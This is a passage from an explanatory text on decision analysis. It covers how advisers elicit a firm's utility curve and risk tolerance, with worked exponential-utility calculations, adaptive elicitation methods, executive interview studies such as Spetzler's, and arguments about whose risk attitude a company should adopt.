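certainty equivalent = −R × ln[p₁ exp(−x₁/R) + … + pₙ exp(−xₙ/R)]

For the even chance of 20 or 60 above, with R = 75, the two exponentials are 0.766 and 0.449. Their average is 0.608, and −75 × ln(0.608) is 37.4. Adding 20 to both prizes adds exactly 20 to the certainty equivalent, so the last column of the first table rises from 37.4 to 57.4. An adviser can therefore value a project without knowing what else the firm owns, if the project's result doesn't depend on the firm's other results.

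When the possible results are small compared with R, the risk premium is roughly the variance of the payoff divided by 2R. When R is very large, the curve is close to a straight line.

To find R quickly, the adviser asks for the largest sum Y such that the manager would accept an even chance of gaining Y or losing Y/2. The usual rule takes Y as R. The rule is approximate, as we can see by setting the expected utility of the gamble equal to that of doing nothing:

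0.5 × exp(−Y/R) + 0.5 × exp(Y/2R) = 1

If z stands for exp(Y/2R), this becomes z³ − 2z² + 1 = 0. The only positive solutions are z = 1, which means no gamble at all, and z = 1.618, which gives Y = 0.962 × R. A manager who names $10 million therefore has an R of $10.4 million. The 4% error from using Y itself as R hardly matters, since few managers could say whether they meant $10 million or $10.4 million.

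Philippe Delquié gave R another meaning in *Interpretation of the Risk Tolerance Coefficient in Terms of Maximum Acceptable Loss* (2008). Exponential utility has a ceiling, so no gain can make up for a big enough loss. Suppose a gamble loses L with probability q and otherwise pays an enormous sum. The term for the enormous sum becomes negligible, leaving a certainty equivalent of −R × ln(q) − L, so the manager should refuse whenever L exceeds R × ln(1/q). When q is about 0.37, ln(1/q) equals 1, so R is the largest loss the manager would risk at a 37% chance, whatever the possible gain.

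With a 50% chance of loss, the limit is 0.69 × R, which provides a check on an answer to the first question. If a manager says that R is $10 million, the adviser can ask whether the firm would really turn down an even chance of losing $7 million or gaining $1 billion. If the manager would accept the gamble, either R is larger than $10 million or the curve is not exponential.

### Reading risk tolerance from a share in a project

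Managers may find it easier to say how much of a project they would want than to name a sum for an imaginary coin toss. Michael Walls, who advised oil companies on risk, published a worksheet in 1994 based on the first kind of question. One project has a 15% chance of earning $45 million and otherwise loses $3 million. The firm can take all of it or share it with partners. The table gives the results in millions of dollars for R = 25.

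| Share | Gain | Loss | Average payoff | Certainty equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 11.25 | 0.75 | 1.05 | 0.72 |
| 50% | 22.50 | 1.50 | 2.10 | 0.93 |
| 75% | 33.75 | 2.25 | 3.15 | 0.79 |
| 100% | 45.00 | 3.00 | 4.20 | 0.42 |

A firm that cared only about the average payoff would take the whole project. If a firm prefers a half share, its R is about $25 million, because at that value a half share has the highest certainty equivalent.

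The firm's answer gives only a rough value for R. If the firm could choose any percentage, its best share would be about 2.03% for each $1 million of R, so a preference for exactly one half would mean an R of $24.7 million. But a firm that chooses between quarters would take a half share with any R from about $18 million to $31 million. For another project, with an even chance of gaining $20 million or losing $8 million, the certainty equivalent is $1.0 million if R is $18 million and $2.9 million if R is $31 million. The firm should accept the project in either case, but this range is too wide to show whether it should sell the project for $2 million.

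The question also works only if managers take the 15% at face value. Under the usual formula for probability weighting, people treat a 15% chance of a gain as about 23%. If the managers did this and gave the loss the remaining 77% of the weight, a preference for a half share would imply an R of about $16 million. Allowing for loss aversion would move the estimate the other way, because managers who dread the $3 million loss will take a smaller share than their curve alone would justify.

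The variance shortcut gives a certainty equivalent of −$1.7 million for the full project, but the exact figure is +$0.4 million. The shortcut is so far off because a rare large gain adds a lot to the variance but poses little danger.

### Treating the answers as noisy

All the methods so far produce a single curve. An adviser who prefers to acknowledge that the answers leave the true curve uncertain can model the errors in two common ways. One adds a random error to each answer separately. The other assumes that the person's curve varies from one occasion to the next, for instance because the person feels more cautious on some days.

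Of the manager's first answers, 0.36 for $20,000 implies an R of about $56,000 by the exponential formula, while 0.50 for $40,000 implies about $122,000. If each answer has its own error, the adviser should look for one R between these values. If the manager's attitude varies, both values may have been right when she answered, and the adviser should ask the questions again on another day to find out how much R changes.

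Gu and colleagues avoid choosing a formula for the curve. They use a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over whole curves in which nearby sums tend to have similar utilities. The model has two parts,

u(x) = m(x) + z(x)

where m(x) is a general trend, which may be one of the standard formulas, and z(x) is a smooth departure from it. The answers then update the distribution. Where the adviser has asked many questions, the plausible curves lie close together, and in the gaps they spread out. The adviser ends up with a best estimate and a range around it for every sum.

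Joining the points is a special case that treats utility as wandering at random between one answer and the next. It tends to give ranges that are too narrow. In a demonstration with 12 points from a wavy function, the 95% ranges around the joined lines contained the true function far less than 95% of the time, and a smoother process did much better. The wavy function looked nothing like a utility curve, so the example shows how the fault arises but not how large it would be for a manager. Joined lines also have no curvature except at their corners, so they can't show how risk-averse someone is at a particular sum.

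In simulations and on two published data sets, the Gaussian process gave smaller squared errors than the formulas or the joined lines. But it is fitted to the measured points, so if probability weighting has pushed them all in one direction, it will give a narrow range around the wrong curve.

### Keeping every curve that fits

Another approach keeps every curve that agrees with the answers, without assigning probabilities to the curves. Suppose a manager prefers a sure $35,000 to a 40% chance of $100,000, but prefers a 60% chance of $100,000 to the $35,000. The utility of $35,000 must then be between 0.4 and 0.6. If the adviser also assumes that the curve is concave, the utility of $20,000 must be between 0.23 and 0.51, and that of $60,000 at least 0.63.

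Benjamin Armbruster and Erick Delage (2015) proposed preference-robust optimisation, which judges each option by the curve in the set least favourable to it and chooses the option whose worst case is best. Take a choice between a sure $20,000 and an even chance of $60,000 or nothing. The lowest utility that any curve in the set gives is 0.23 for the sure sum and 0.32 for the gamble, so the rule picks the gamble. But some curves in the set give the sure sum 0.51 and the gamble 0.38, and if one of these is the manager's, the sure sum was the better choice.

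Even without this rule, the adviser can check whether every curve in the set favours the same option. If they all do, the answers are enough to settle the decision, however uncertain the curve is. If not, the adviser needs to ask more questions.

### Choosing the next question

The next question should rule out as many of the remaining curves as possible. The polyhedral method, which Olivier Toubia, John Hauser and Duncan Simester developed for market research in 2004, uses geometry to choose such a question. *Modified Polyhedral Method to Elicit Shape-Free Utility and Reduction of Conservatism* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to utility curves for money.

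The method approximates the curve with straight lines between a few sums, called breakpoints. With breakpoints at 0, 35, 60 and 100, three increases in utility describe the whole curve, and they must be positive and add up to 1. All possible curves form a flat-sided shape, a polyhedron, and each answer cuts off part of it. For example, a manager who prefers a sure 35 to a 40% chance of 100 rules out every curve whose first increase is below 0.4. The computer finds a central point of the remaining shape and the direction in which the shape is longest. It then designs a choice between a sure sum and a gamble so that the answer will cut the shape through that point, roughly at right angles to that direction.

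Approximating a smooth utility curve with straight pieces can make a truthful answer look impossible. Wei, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility*, give an example, with sums shown here in thousands of dollars. The breakpoints are 0, 10, 50 and 100, and a manager compares a sure 30 with a gamble that has a 45% chance of 10 and a 55% chance of 50. On her true curve, the sure 30 has a utility of 0.510 and the gamble has an expected utility of 0.498, so she prefers the sure 30. On the straight piece from 10 to 50, the utility of 30 is only 0.470, halfway between the utilities of 10 and 50, so her choice would imply that 50 is worse than 10. Zhang and colleagues solve this by making every sum that appears in a question a breakpoint.

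They tested the method on a simulated manager with an S-shaped curve, but did not give the computer the shape in advance. The table gives the results on a utility scale from 0 to 1.

| Questions | Largest error of the central estimate | Widest remaining range |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.19 | 0.99 |
| 30 | 0.12 | 0.59 |
| 50 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.29 |

The central estimate becomes fairly good long before the answers rule out other curves. After ten questions, the utility of at least one sum could still be almost anything. An adviser who assumed a concave curve would need fewer questions, but would get the wrong curve if the manager's was really S-shaped.

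Wei and colleagues object that nobody has proved that the polyhedral method always closes in on the true curve. Successive cuts can be nearly parallel, and in one of their examples the first four questions did not narrow the range at one breakpoint at all. Their own method works in rounds of cuts at right angles to each other. For a curve with five straight pieces, each round takes four questions and shrinks the radius of the smallest ball containing the remaining shape by at least 13%. Halving the radius takes at most 20 questions, and usually fewer.

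They tested it on a simulated manager with a very concave exponential curve, whose R was one twenty-fourth of the range of money. After 15 questions, the average gap between the true curve and the worst remaining curve was at most 0.04. After 100 questions it was 0.014, although the gap at a single sum could still be 0.20. The result depended on the starting breakpoints. With a different set, the average gap after the first four questions was 0.44 instead of 0.10. The method needs an upper limit on how steep the curve can be, and the test used the exact figure, which an adviser would not know.

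The guarantee can make the questions harder to answer, because the computer may have to offer gambles with several prizes and awkward chances to make its cuts at exactly the right angle. Few managers could reliably answer one question in the paper, which, scaled to a range of $40,000, is a choice between a 75.1% chance of $5,000 and a gamble with a 24.6% chance of $15,000 and a 0.3% chance of $25,000.

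### Allowing for probability weighting

Both methods assume that the manager obeys expected utility. Zhang, Delage and Xu (2026), in *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall*, drop this assumption and keep a joint set of utility curves and probability weights that agree with the answers. The first questions compare a chance of the largest gain with a smaller sure gain, and do the same for losses. The next questions use gambles between the largest loss and the largest gain to connect the two halves of the curve. In their example, ten of these questions gave an estimate of 1.019 for the ratio of the largest gain's value to the largest loss's value, when the true ratio was 1.023. The last questions mix gains and losses of all sizes.

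The researchers then used the estimates to predict a simulated manager's choices between random gambles and random sure sums. With 50 questions each for gains, losses and the final mixed gambles, the predictions were right 98% of the time. A real manager would need several hours to answer these 150 questions and the additional ones that connect the two halves. Random choices also include many that are not close, and any reasonable curve would predict those.

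It is harder to separate the weights from the curve. A manager who values an even chance of $100,000 at $42,000 may have a straight curve and distorted weights, or a concave curve and correct ones. Asking the same kind of question with other chances and sure sums would not show which, because a bend in the weights can produce the same answers as any bend in the curve. The split between them therefore depends on assuming that the curve for gains is concave, and on which of the remaining possibilities the computer takes as its central estimate. The trade-off method separates the two by the design of its questions.

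### When the manager makes a mistake

The simulated managers in all these tests never made a mistake, which matters more for adaptive methods than for a simple fit. To halve the set of curves, the computer looks for nearly balanced choices, and people contradict themselves most often on these. Suppose the manager from the beginning of this section really has the exponential curve with R = $75,000, on which $40,000 has a utility of 0.56. The adviser offers her $40,000 or a 53% chance of $100,000. She should take the sure sum, but the options are close and she picks the gamble. The adviser then discards every curve on which $40,000 has a utility above 0.53, including her true one, and no later answer can restore it.

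Dimitris Bertsimas and Allison O'Hair (2013) protect against this by allowing for a limited number of wrong answers. Chen and Liu (2026) instead look for the rising, concave and not too steep curve that makes the observed choices most probable, given that some are errors. With either approach, the mistake over the $40,000 would move the estimate but would not exclude the true curve. The adviser would need more answers to reach the same precision.

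## What happened when executives were interviewed

The first researchers to interview managers did little to catch the managers' errors. C. Jackson Grayson interviewed American oil and gas drillers for a 1960 book. He described imaginary drilling deals, asked each driller whether he would take the deal that day, and looked for the chance of success at which the driller had no preference between taking and refusing it. Paul Green questioned 16 managers at a large chemical company for a 1963 article, and Ralph Swalm questioned about 100 executives for one in 1966. Some of their curves had strange shapes, bending one way and then the other. Fishburn and Kochenberger later took their 30 curves from these three studies and two others.

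Carl Spetzler, an analyst at the Stanford Research Institute, suspected in 1968 that the interviews had produced the strange shapes. Grayson gave his drillers nothing to help them picture a probability, and almost all their answers were multiples of 5%. Small errors also had large effects. If a driller requires a 90% chance of success before he will risk a particular loss, that loss has a utility of −9 on a scale where doing nothing is 0 and success is 1. If he says 95% instead, the utility is −19. Grayson knew of the problem, but he had time to show only one driller, Bill Beard, his own curve. Beard then removed most of the inconsistencies.

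Green and Swalm built later questions on earlier answers, so errors accumulated as in midpoint chaining. Cramer and Smith averaged the answers of people at one company and treated the result as the company's curve, without asking whether the group would accept it.

### One company's search for a shared curve

Spetzler tried to avoid these faults at a corporation he called Gamma Industrial. The company had sales of about $2 billion a year, earned about $100 million after tax and invested about $90 million. He interviewed 36 executives, including the president and vice presidents, for an average of an hour and a half each.

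Each executive considered 40 imaginary investments, 20 costing $3 million and 20 costing $50 million. Every investment would either succeed or fail, and Spetzler gave both results in present value, which is what the future cash is worth today after subtracting the investment. For instance, Spetzler asked whether the executive would recommend a $3 million project with a 75% chance of ending up $5 million ahead and a 25% chance of ending up $3 million behind. If the executive said yes, Spetzler lowered the chance of success to 60%, and continued until the executive was no longer sure. On average, this project breaks even at a 37.5% chance of success.

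He showed each chance on a two-coloured disc, much like the wheel in a standard gamble. Some executives changed their answers considerably when they saw the disc, and others could not have answered without it. He also told them to describe the policy they would recommend for the company, given its financial position, rather than the decisions they were already making.

No executive accepted a chance of success below the break-even point, but they agreed on little else. One $50 million project, which would either gain $30 million or lose $25 million, broke even at a 45% chance of success. Even failure would be equivalent to earning about 1% a year on the investment, yet at least one executive wanted a 95% chance of success before approving the project.

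Executives demanded a larger margin over the break-even chance when more money was at stake, mainly among the $50 million projects. They also disagreed more on those projects, where an individual's answer differed from the group's average by 12 to 17 percentage points, compared with 8 to 12 points on the $3 million projects. The cost of a project mattered much less than its possible results, so one curve for present value could serve projects of different cost.

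Spetzler saw several patterns that made the answers less reliable. Executives who had just considered large losses became less cautious about small ones. Some began to feel that with so many projects they could count on luck to even out. Some adopted a fixed rule early on, which made their answers consistent but reflected their feelings less well.

He first fitted each person's answers with a logarithmic curve and showed some of the executives the chances it implied. Several were dissatisfied, particularly with the chances for small gains and losses. He then added a bend at zero:

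u(x) = ln[x + C − D × (√(x² + E²) − E)]

Here x is the present value in millions of dollars, and C acts like the company's wealth. D makes the curve steeper for losses than for gains, and E smooths the change in slope between them. With D = 0.4, a further million lost counts roughly 2.3 times as much as a further million gained, when the sums are well above E and small compared with C. This is close to 2.25, the usual figure for loss aversion.

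When Spetzler showed executives the chances implied by this version, all of them preferred these to their original answers. This may be partly because the formula is flexible, with three numbers to adjust, and partly because the executives liked tidier answers.

Spetzler then interviewed the seven top executives again. They asked for smaller sums, so he used investments of $300,000 and $5 million, with five projects at each level. Each executive ranked the projects, named a chance of success for each, and revised the chances after comparing the projects in pairs. Their attitudes had changed little in about six months. But when he retested some middle managers, their answers had moved towards the averages in a report he had sent them. He concluded that they would welcome a stated policy, but they may simply have been giving the answers they thought their superiors wanted.

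Two months after agreeing to this second round, the top executives met to choose a policy. One of them volunteered to defend his view that the company should ignore risk on projects of up to $5 million and consider only the average result. He assumed that the company could raise almost any amount at 10% a year and that 10% was an acceptable return. He also assumed that the company made enough such investments for luck to even out, and that its analysts could estimate the chances accurately.

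His colleagues accepted this reasoning for the $300,000 projects, but not for the $5 million ones, of which the company approved only about five a year. They also saw that ignoring risk on small projects would mean approving many more of them, and nobody wanted a larger investment budget. One executive suggested raising the required return to 12% instead of rejecting projects for being risky.

At a second meeting five months later, they chose a trial policy of ignoring risk on the smaller projects and using the curve of one of the seven (C = 65, D = 0.1, E = 2) for the larger ones. The table compares the chance of success required under this curve with the chance required under a more cautious colleague's curve (C = 70, D = 0.4).

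| Project (millions of dollars) | Break-even chance | Chosen curve | Cautious colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain 10 or lose 9 | 47% | 55% | 67% |
| Gain 32 or lose 13.5 | 30% | 41% | 54% |
| Gain 95 or lose 20 | 17% | 33% | 45% |

No single exponential curve matches the chosen policy, because the curve would need a risk tolerance of about $31 million for the project in the top row and about $62 million for the one in the bottom row.

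At both levels the group chose a bolder policy than the average of its members' individual answers. Spetzler points out that social psychologists had often seen groups shift towards risk. Averaging the individual curves, as Cramer and Smith did, would have produced a more cautious policy that the group might not have accepted. Who spoke first may also have affected the outcome. A company whose most confident speaker was its most cautious executive might have ended up with a different curve.

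### Losses, and losses that ruin the firm

All of Spetzler's projects offered a chance of gain, and no executive took a risk that was unfavourable on average. Other researchers asked managers to choose between losses, and most preferred to gamble.

Laughhunn, Payne and Crum (1980), in *Managerial Risk Preferences for Below-Target Returns*, tested 237 managers from 53 firms in the United States, Canada, West Germany and the Netherlands, of whom 224 gave usable answers. A computer first offered each manager a choice between a sure loss of $10 and an even chance of losing $20 or nothing. Managers who chose the gamble were then offered others with a larger chance of losing $20 and a small chance of a gain that kept the average at −$10. The program searched for the chance p of the $20 loss at which the manager had no preference between the gamble and the sure loss.

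The researchers assumed that a loss of s dollars is as bad as s raised to a power α. Indifference then means that p × 20^α = 10^α, so

α = ln(1/p) / ln 2.

A manager who names p = 0.7 has an α of 0.51, and finds losing $20 only 1.43 times as bad as losing $10. Any α below 1 means the manager is risk-seeking for losses. Averaged across the questions, 71% of the managers had an α below 1, and half had one below 0.5. Some groups imagined that the money was their own and others that it was their company's, with sums of up to $4 million, but the differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

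The researchers told one group of 75 managers that a loss of $20 million could bankrupt their firm. Of the 75, 34 had been cautious in questions about smaller losses, and 48 were cautious when the gamble included the $20 million loss. These 48 are the 64% who the paper's abstract says "switched" to caution, but the paper's other figures imply that 21 managers switched to caution and 7 switched away from it.

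These choices don't prove that managers' utility curves bend upwards for losses. Under the usual formula for probability weighting, people treat an even chance of a loss as a probability of about 0.45. A manager with a straight curve would therefore still prefer the first gamble to the sure loss, and the researchers would record an α below 1.

In *Risk Taking Over Gains and Losses*, Wehrung (1989) asked executives about gains and losses in the same business setting. He recruited them from 29 oil companies in Houston and Calgary, and 113 answered every question. Each imagined that his firm had put $60 million into a joint exploration venture, and named the lowest price at which it should sell its share. Wehrung counted an executive as risk-seeking if this price was above the venture's average result and cautious if it was below. In the last question, the executive instead named the chance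 of success that would make keeping the share as good as breaking even.

| Prospects of the venture (millions of dollars, after recovering the 60) | Risk-seeking | Neutral | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% chance of gaining 60, otherwise 0 | 39% | 35% | 27% |
| 75% chance of gaining 60, otherwise 0 | 24% | 43% | 33% |
| 25% chance of losing 60, otherwise 0 | 39% | 44% | 17% |
| 75% chance of losing 60, otherwise 0 | 54% | 37% | 9% |
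| 25% chance of gaining 60, otherwise lose 60 | 57% | 35% | 9% |
| 75% chance of gaining 60, otherwise lose 60 | 38% | 39% | 23% |
| Gain or lose 60, executive names the chance | 33% | 28% | 39% |

The typical executive was risk-seeking or risk-neutral when losses were likely. A 75% chance of losing $60 million is an average loss of $45 million, but the executives would on average pay only about $35 million to be rid of such a venture. They were not generally cautious about gains, although prospect theory predicts that people will be. Wehrung found almost no relation between an executive's attitude to gains and his attitude to losses.

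As with students, the executives' answers depended on how the question was asked. Executives usually looked bolder when they named a price than when they named a chance. The gap was largest when the priced venture would probably lose money. In that case, 71 of 104 executives were bolder when naming a price and 19 were bolder when naming a chance.

Wehrung also checked whether each executive's seven answers could come from a single utility curve. For 59 of the 113 (52%), they could. The share rises to 74% if each executive may change one answer by up to 10% of its possible range. The test is fairly easy to pass, because a rising curve of any shape would do. None of the 59 consistent executives had a curve that was cautious throughout, although much of economics and finance assumes one.

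Oil executives may be bolder than most managers. Some may also have regarded the $60 million as already spent and seen getting part of it back as a gain. In that case, their answers about losses would really show risk-seeking for gains.

Executives in the interview studies did not lose any money. *Are CEOs Expected Utility Maximizers?* (List and Mason, 2009) tested choices with real losses, using 29 chief executives of Costa Rican coffee mills and 101 students. The executives first earned at least $100 each in other experiments. They then made 40 choices between pairs of gambles that could cost them $80, $30 or nothing, and played one of their choices for real. For students, the sums were a tenth as large.

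Under expected utility, cutting the chance of the worst loss by one percentage point should be worth about the same whatever the initial chance. List and Mason estimated that people would pay $1.70, or 34 cents a point, to cut the chance of losing $80 from 10% to 5%, with a loss of $30 becoming more likely instead. They would pay $1.35, or 54 cents a point, to cut the chance of losing $80 from 5% to 2.5%. Executives and students gave almost the same figures, and both groups violated expected utility.

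List and Mason conclude that policies based on expected costs and benefits understate what people would pay to avoid rare disasters. Their estimates support this only for the smallest risks. Cutting the risk from 10% to 5% saves $2.50 on average, more than the $1.70 people would pay.

### Reading risk tolerance from past decisions

An adviser can avoid imaginary questions by studying what a firm has done. If the firm took a half share in a project when it could have taken all of it, the calculation in the last section gives a rough value for its risk tolerance, R. Its bids for drilling rights can also be used to estimate R, because a more cautious firm will bid less for the same prospect. Michael Walls and James Dyer estimated oil companies' risk tolerance from their exploration decisions in 1996, and in one such calculation a set of offshore bids implied an R of $33 million.

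These estimates depend on what the firm believed at the time. Suppose a firm was just willing to drill a prospect that would gain it $50 million if there was oil and lose it $10 million if there was not.

| Chance of oil the firm believed in | Implied R |
|---|---|
| 20% | $131 million |
| 25% | $55 million |
| 30% | $36 million |

If the geologists' estimate has not survived, an error of five percentage points in reconstructing it can more than double the calculated R. The analyst also usually doesn't know whether the firm was only just willing to accept the prospect. Accepting it shows only that R was at least the calculated value, and refusing it shows only that R was lower. A firm may also refuse a good prospect because its budget is spent or its drilling crews are busy.

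Past decisions involved real money, but they may not reflect a policy that anyone would defend. Gamma's top executives were willing to be almost neutral about risk when a project could gain or lose up to $300,000, but they agreed that the company's actual practice was much more cautious. Spetzler thought that middle managers probably stopped many risky proposals before top management saw them. If so, a utility curve inferred from the approved projects would also have reflected those managers' caution.

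The economist Timothy Taylor explains one reason for such caution in *Are Firms Too Risk-Averse?* (2020), a post on his blog Conversable Economist about an article by Dan Lovallo, Tim Koller, Robert Uhlaner and Daniel Kahneman. Top managers may fear being replaced over a single failed project, so they may prefer to make minor changes to existing products, copy competitors' products and cut costs, even when a new product would be worth the risk to the company.

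### How managers think about risk

James March and Zur Shapira compared decision theory with executives' own ideas of risk in *Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking* (1987) and concluded that managers are quite insensitive to estimates of probability. This is a problem for any interview that asks for a probability. If a manager hardly distinguishes 60% from 75%, her answer could fall anywhere between them, and the utility of the loss could be anything from −1.5 to −3 on the scale used above for the driller.

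March and Shapira also found that managers sharply distinguish taking risks from gambling. Executives who see risk-taking as a matter of skill may therefore not recognise their own decisions in a question about a coin or a coloured disc. In his later book *Risk Taking*, Shapira argues that managers' decisions are far more subjective than classical theory assumes. He found that they care more about the size of a possible result than about its probability.

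Performance targets are the third difference that March and Shapira describe. Laughhunn and colleagues assumed a target of zero and told the managers in their company groups that their decisions would be judged against a zero return. In a real company, the target is often a budget or last year's profit, and it changes. Suppose a manager has an α of 0.5, so that a shortfall counts as its square root, and can choose between a sure $8 million and an even chance of $12 million or $4 million. With a target of $6 million, the sure option has no shortfall, so he takes it. With a target of $10 million, the sure option falls short by $2 million, which counts as √2, or 1.41. The gamble has an even chance of falling short by $6 million, which counts as half of √6, or 1.22, so he gambles. If the budget round changed his target, an adviser who interviewed him before and after it could draw two different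 curves.

In *Characteristics of Risk Taking Executives* (1990), Kenneth MacCrimmon and Donald Wehrung studied more than 500 top executives to find which kinds take risks. They used 13 measures of risk-taking, based on theory, naturally occurring situations and attitudes. The most successful executives took the most risk, and the most mature took the least.

This does not show that taking risks makes executives successful. If many people take big risks with their careers, those who succeed will be both successful and bold, while those who fail may no longer be top executives. Success may also make people bolder. The finding matters to an adviser mainly because the curve will depend on whom the company chooses to interview.

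### Obstacles in practice

Before asking about trade-offs, the interviewer has to make sure that the executives all mean the same thing by risk. Ruhm, Atkins and colleagues, in *Elicitation and Elucidation of Risk Preferences* (2005), a report by a working party of insurance actuaries, found that executives often mean different things. Actuaries who insure property tend to think about the final loss on a block of policies, which may take decades to settle. Many who insure lives think about whether the company will have enough capital next year. Ruhm and colleagues recommend interviewing executives separately and then reconciling their answers as a group, as Spetzler did.

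The wording of a question can reverse the answer. The working party told actuarial students that a supplier's price rise would cost their company $6 million. Some chose between a plan with a certain extra cost of $4 million and a plan with a one-third chance of no extra cost and a two-thirds chance of $6 million. Of these 97 students, 61 chose the gamble. Other students saw the same plans described as savings, either $2 million for certain or a one-third chance of $6 million, and only 12 of 96 chose the gamble. Ruhm and colleagues suggest putting the same trade-off to executives in several forms and considering the answers together.

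Executives also have to answer the questions on the firm's behalf, not their own. Spetzler reminded his interviewees of the company's finances, but a reminder can't remove a person's own interests. Ruhm and colleagues note that a manager about to retire may be very cautious about the next year and quite relaxed about later risks. A new chief executive may take risks that the previous one avoided, or drop everything that looks risky. Bonuses tied to one division can make its managers neglect the rest of the company.

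Laughhunn and colleagues found no significant difference between managers' answers about personal money and company money. This is only limited evidence that managers treat the two alike, because different managers answered the two kinds of question, the sums differed, and nobody's job depended on the result. Whether shareholders would want managers to have this attitude is a separate question.

A manager may answer sincerely for the firm and still withdraw the answer after some thought. Rabin and Bazerman (2019), in *Fretting about Modest Risks Is a Mistake*, argue that much of managers' caution is an error, although economists and decision analysts usually treat it as a preference. Suppose a company can take 20 unrelated projects, each with an even chance of gaining $2 million or losing $1 million. A manager who judges them one at a time may refuse them all. Together they gain $10 million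 on average, and the chance of an overall loss is only about 6%. A curve drawn from this manager's first answers would build the error into company policy. At Gamma, discussing whether luck would even out corrected this kind of mistake for the small projects.

Many managers don't want to use a utility curve. MacCrimmon and Wehrung reported in 1986 that managers knew the rule of expected utility but did not apply it. Laughhunn and colleagues cite surveys from the 1970s in which firms preferred simpler methods, such as calculating how soon a project would pay back its cost, or raising the discount rate for risky projects. They suspect that managers ignored the formal models because the models did not define risk the way managers do.

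Gamma's executives were unusually willing participants. Most had technical training, and the company had been discounting its future cash flows for more than ten years. But at the end of the first meeting the top executive said that the choice was "too big of a policy matter" to settle immediately. At the second meeting, the group agreed to test its policy on real projects but would not let Spetzler tell middle management what the policy was, so the managers who screened most of the company's proposals kept using their own judgement. When Spetzler published his account, neither test project was complete.

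## Whose risk attitude an organisation's curve should express

Gamma's executives chose a curve for their company without asking its shareholders, who would bear most of the gains and losses. Decision analysts and economists disagree about whose attitude to risk a company's curve should express, and have proposed four main candidates.

One option is to use the risk attitude of the manager in charge of the decision. The analyst interviews that manager and uses the resulting curve for that decision only. But Swalm and Spetzler both found that managers in the same company often differ widely in their attitudes to risk, so one division may turn down an investment that another would make.

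Another candidate is a policy that top management declares for the whole firm, as at Gamma. *Risk Sharing, Fiduciary Duty, and Corporate Risk Attitudes* (Smith, 2004) describes the reasoning behind this "subscription model", which is that people who work for the company or buy its shares accept its stated attitude to risk, much as they accept its line of business.

The shareholders are the third candidate, since the managers work on their behalf. The fourth view is that a company needs no curve, because shareholders usually own shares in many companies and one company's bad luck tends to be offset by another's good luck. On this view, a company should value risks of its own, such as a dry oil well, at their average result, and allow for risks that hit all companies together, such as a recession, by using a higher discount rate. According to Csaszar and Eklund's *Revisiting the Unitary Actor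 Assumption* (2026), most economic models of competition still treat a firm as a single actor that maximises profit and ignores risk.

### Rules of thumb for a company's risk tolerance

Ronald Howard, the decision analyst who edited the 1984 collection with Matheson, interviewed top managers at three large oil and chemical companies in the mid-1970s. The table shows their risk tolerance, R in the exponential formula, beside two measures of each company's size. Book value is the shareholders' stake according to the accounts, and market value is the total price of its shares. Sums are in millions of dollars.

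| Company | Risk tolerance | Book value | Market value | Tolerance / book | Tolerance / market |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 150 | 1,000 | 940 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| B | 1,000 | 6,500 | 4,600 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| C | 2,000 | 12,000 | 9,900 | 0.17 | 0.20 |

Howard suggested one-sixth of book value as a starting point for other companies. His associates Peter McNamee and John Celona suggested one-fifth of market value. The two rules agree only if a company's market value is five-sixths of its book value, which was roughly true of these companies at the time. By 2006 the average large American company in the Dow Jones index had a market value about 3.6 times its book value.

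A third rule came from interviews with managers of oil exploration units. Michael Walls, Thomas Morahan and James Dyer suggested in 1995 that a unit's risk tolerance is about a quarter of its annual exploration budget. Bickel's *Some Determinants of Corporate Risk Aversion* (2006) applied all three rules to oil companies' 2005 accounts, using exploration expenses as the budget. The results are in billions of dollars.

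| Company | Quarter of exploration budget | Sixth of book value | Fifth of market value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExxonMobil | 0.24 | 18.5 | 70.4 |
| ChevronTexaco | 0.19 | 10.0 | 24.8 |
| ConocoPhillips | 0.17 | 8.8 | 16.2 |

Suppose ExxonMobil could take a project with an even chance of gaining $1 billion or losing $400 million, an average gain of $300 million. The two rules based on company value give risk tolerances of $70.4 billion and $18.5 billion. Although these differ by a factor of almost four, the certainty equivalents for a project of this size are close, at $297 million and $287 million, so the company should accept under either rule. The exploration rule gives a tolerance of $0.24 billion and a certainty equivalent of minus $234 million, so the company should refuse.

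The exploration rule describes one unit's managers, who may see a $400 million loss as a disaster even when the company could absorb it easily. Howard's rule is based on only three companies in similar industries. The rules describe the attitudes managers had but give no reason why a company ought to have them.

### What shareholders would want

Smith starts from the legal principle that managers must act in the interests of shareholders. He considers a shareholder with a risk tolerance of $100,000 who owns $10,000 worth of shares in a company worth $10 billion. She owns one millionth of the company, so she bears one millionth of its gains and losses. She would therefore like it to act with a risk tolerance a million times her own, or $100 billion, which is ten times the company's value.

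Suppose the company has an even chance of gaining $1 billion or losing $500 million. The shareholder's share of this is an even chance of gaining $1,000 or losing $500. She values it at about $247, only $3 below its average, and so wants the company to value the whole gamble at $247 million. If the company instead set its risk tolerance at one-fifth of its market value, the tolerance would be $2 billion and the company would value the gamble at $113 million.

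The size of the company cancels out of this calculation. If a shareholder's risk tolerance is a proportion p of her wealth, and she has a fraction f of her wealth in the company, then

tolerance she wants for the company = (p / f) × value of the company.

The table gives p/f for several kinds of shareholder.

| Share of wealth in the company | p = 1/3 | p = 1/6 | p = 1/10 | p = 1/25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
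| 1% | 33 | 17 | 10 | 4.0 |
| 5% | 6.7 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 0.80 |
| 10% | 3.3 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 0.40 |
| 100% | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

In a survey Smith cites, Americans aged 51 to 61 had a median p of about one-seventh, and the most cautious tenth were at or below 1/25. Smith concludes that a company whose shareholders have no more than 5% of their wealth in it should have a risk tolerance at least as large as its own value. The table shows a small exception for the most cautious people.

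A manager whose savings and career both depend on the company is in the bottom row. If his p is one-sixth, he wants a risk tolerance of one-sixth of the company's value, or $1.7 billion in the example. This is close to the figures Howard found, so Howard's interviews may have measured the managers' own exposure. Smith argues that a manager's duty of loyalty requires him to set this exposure aside. He thinks most managers try to do what is best for the firm but are too cautious because of loss aversion and a habit of judging gambles one at a time.

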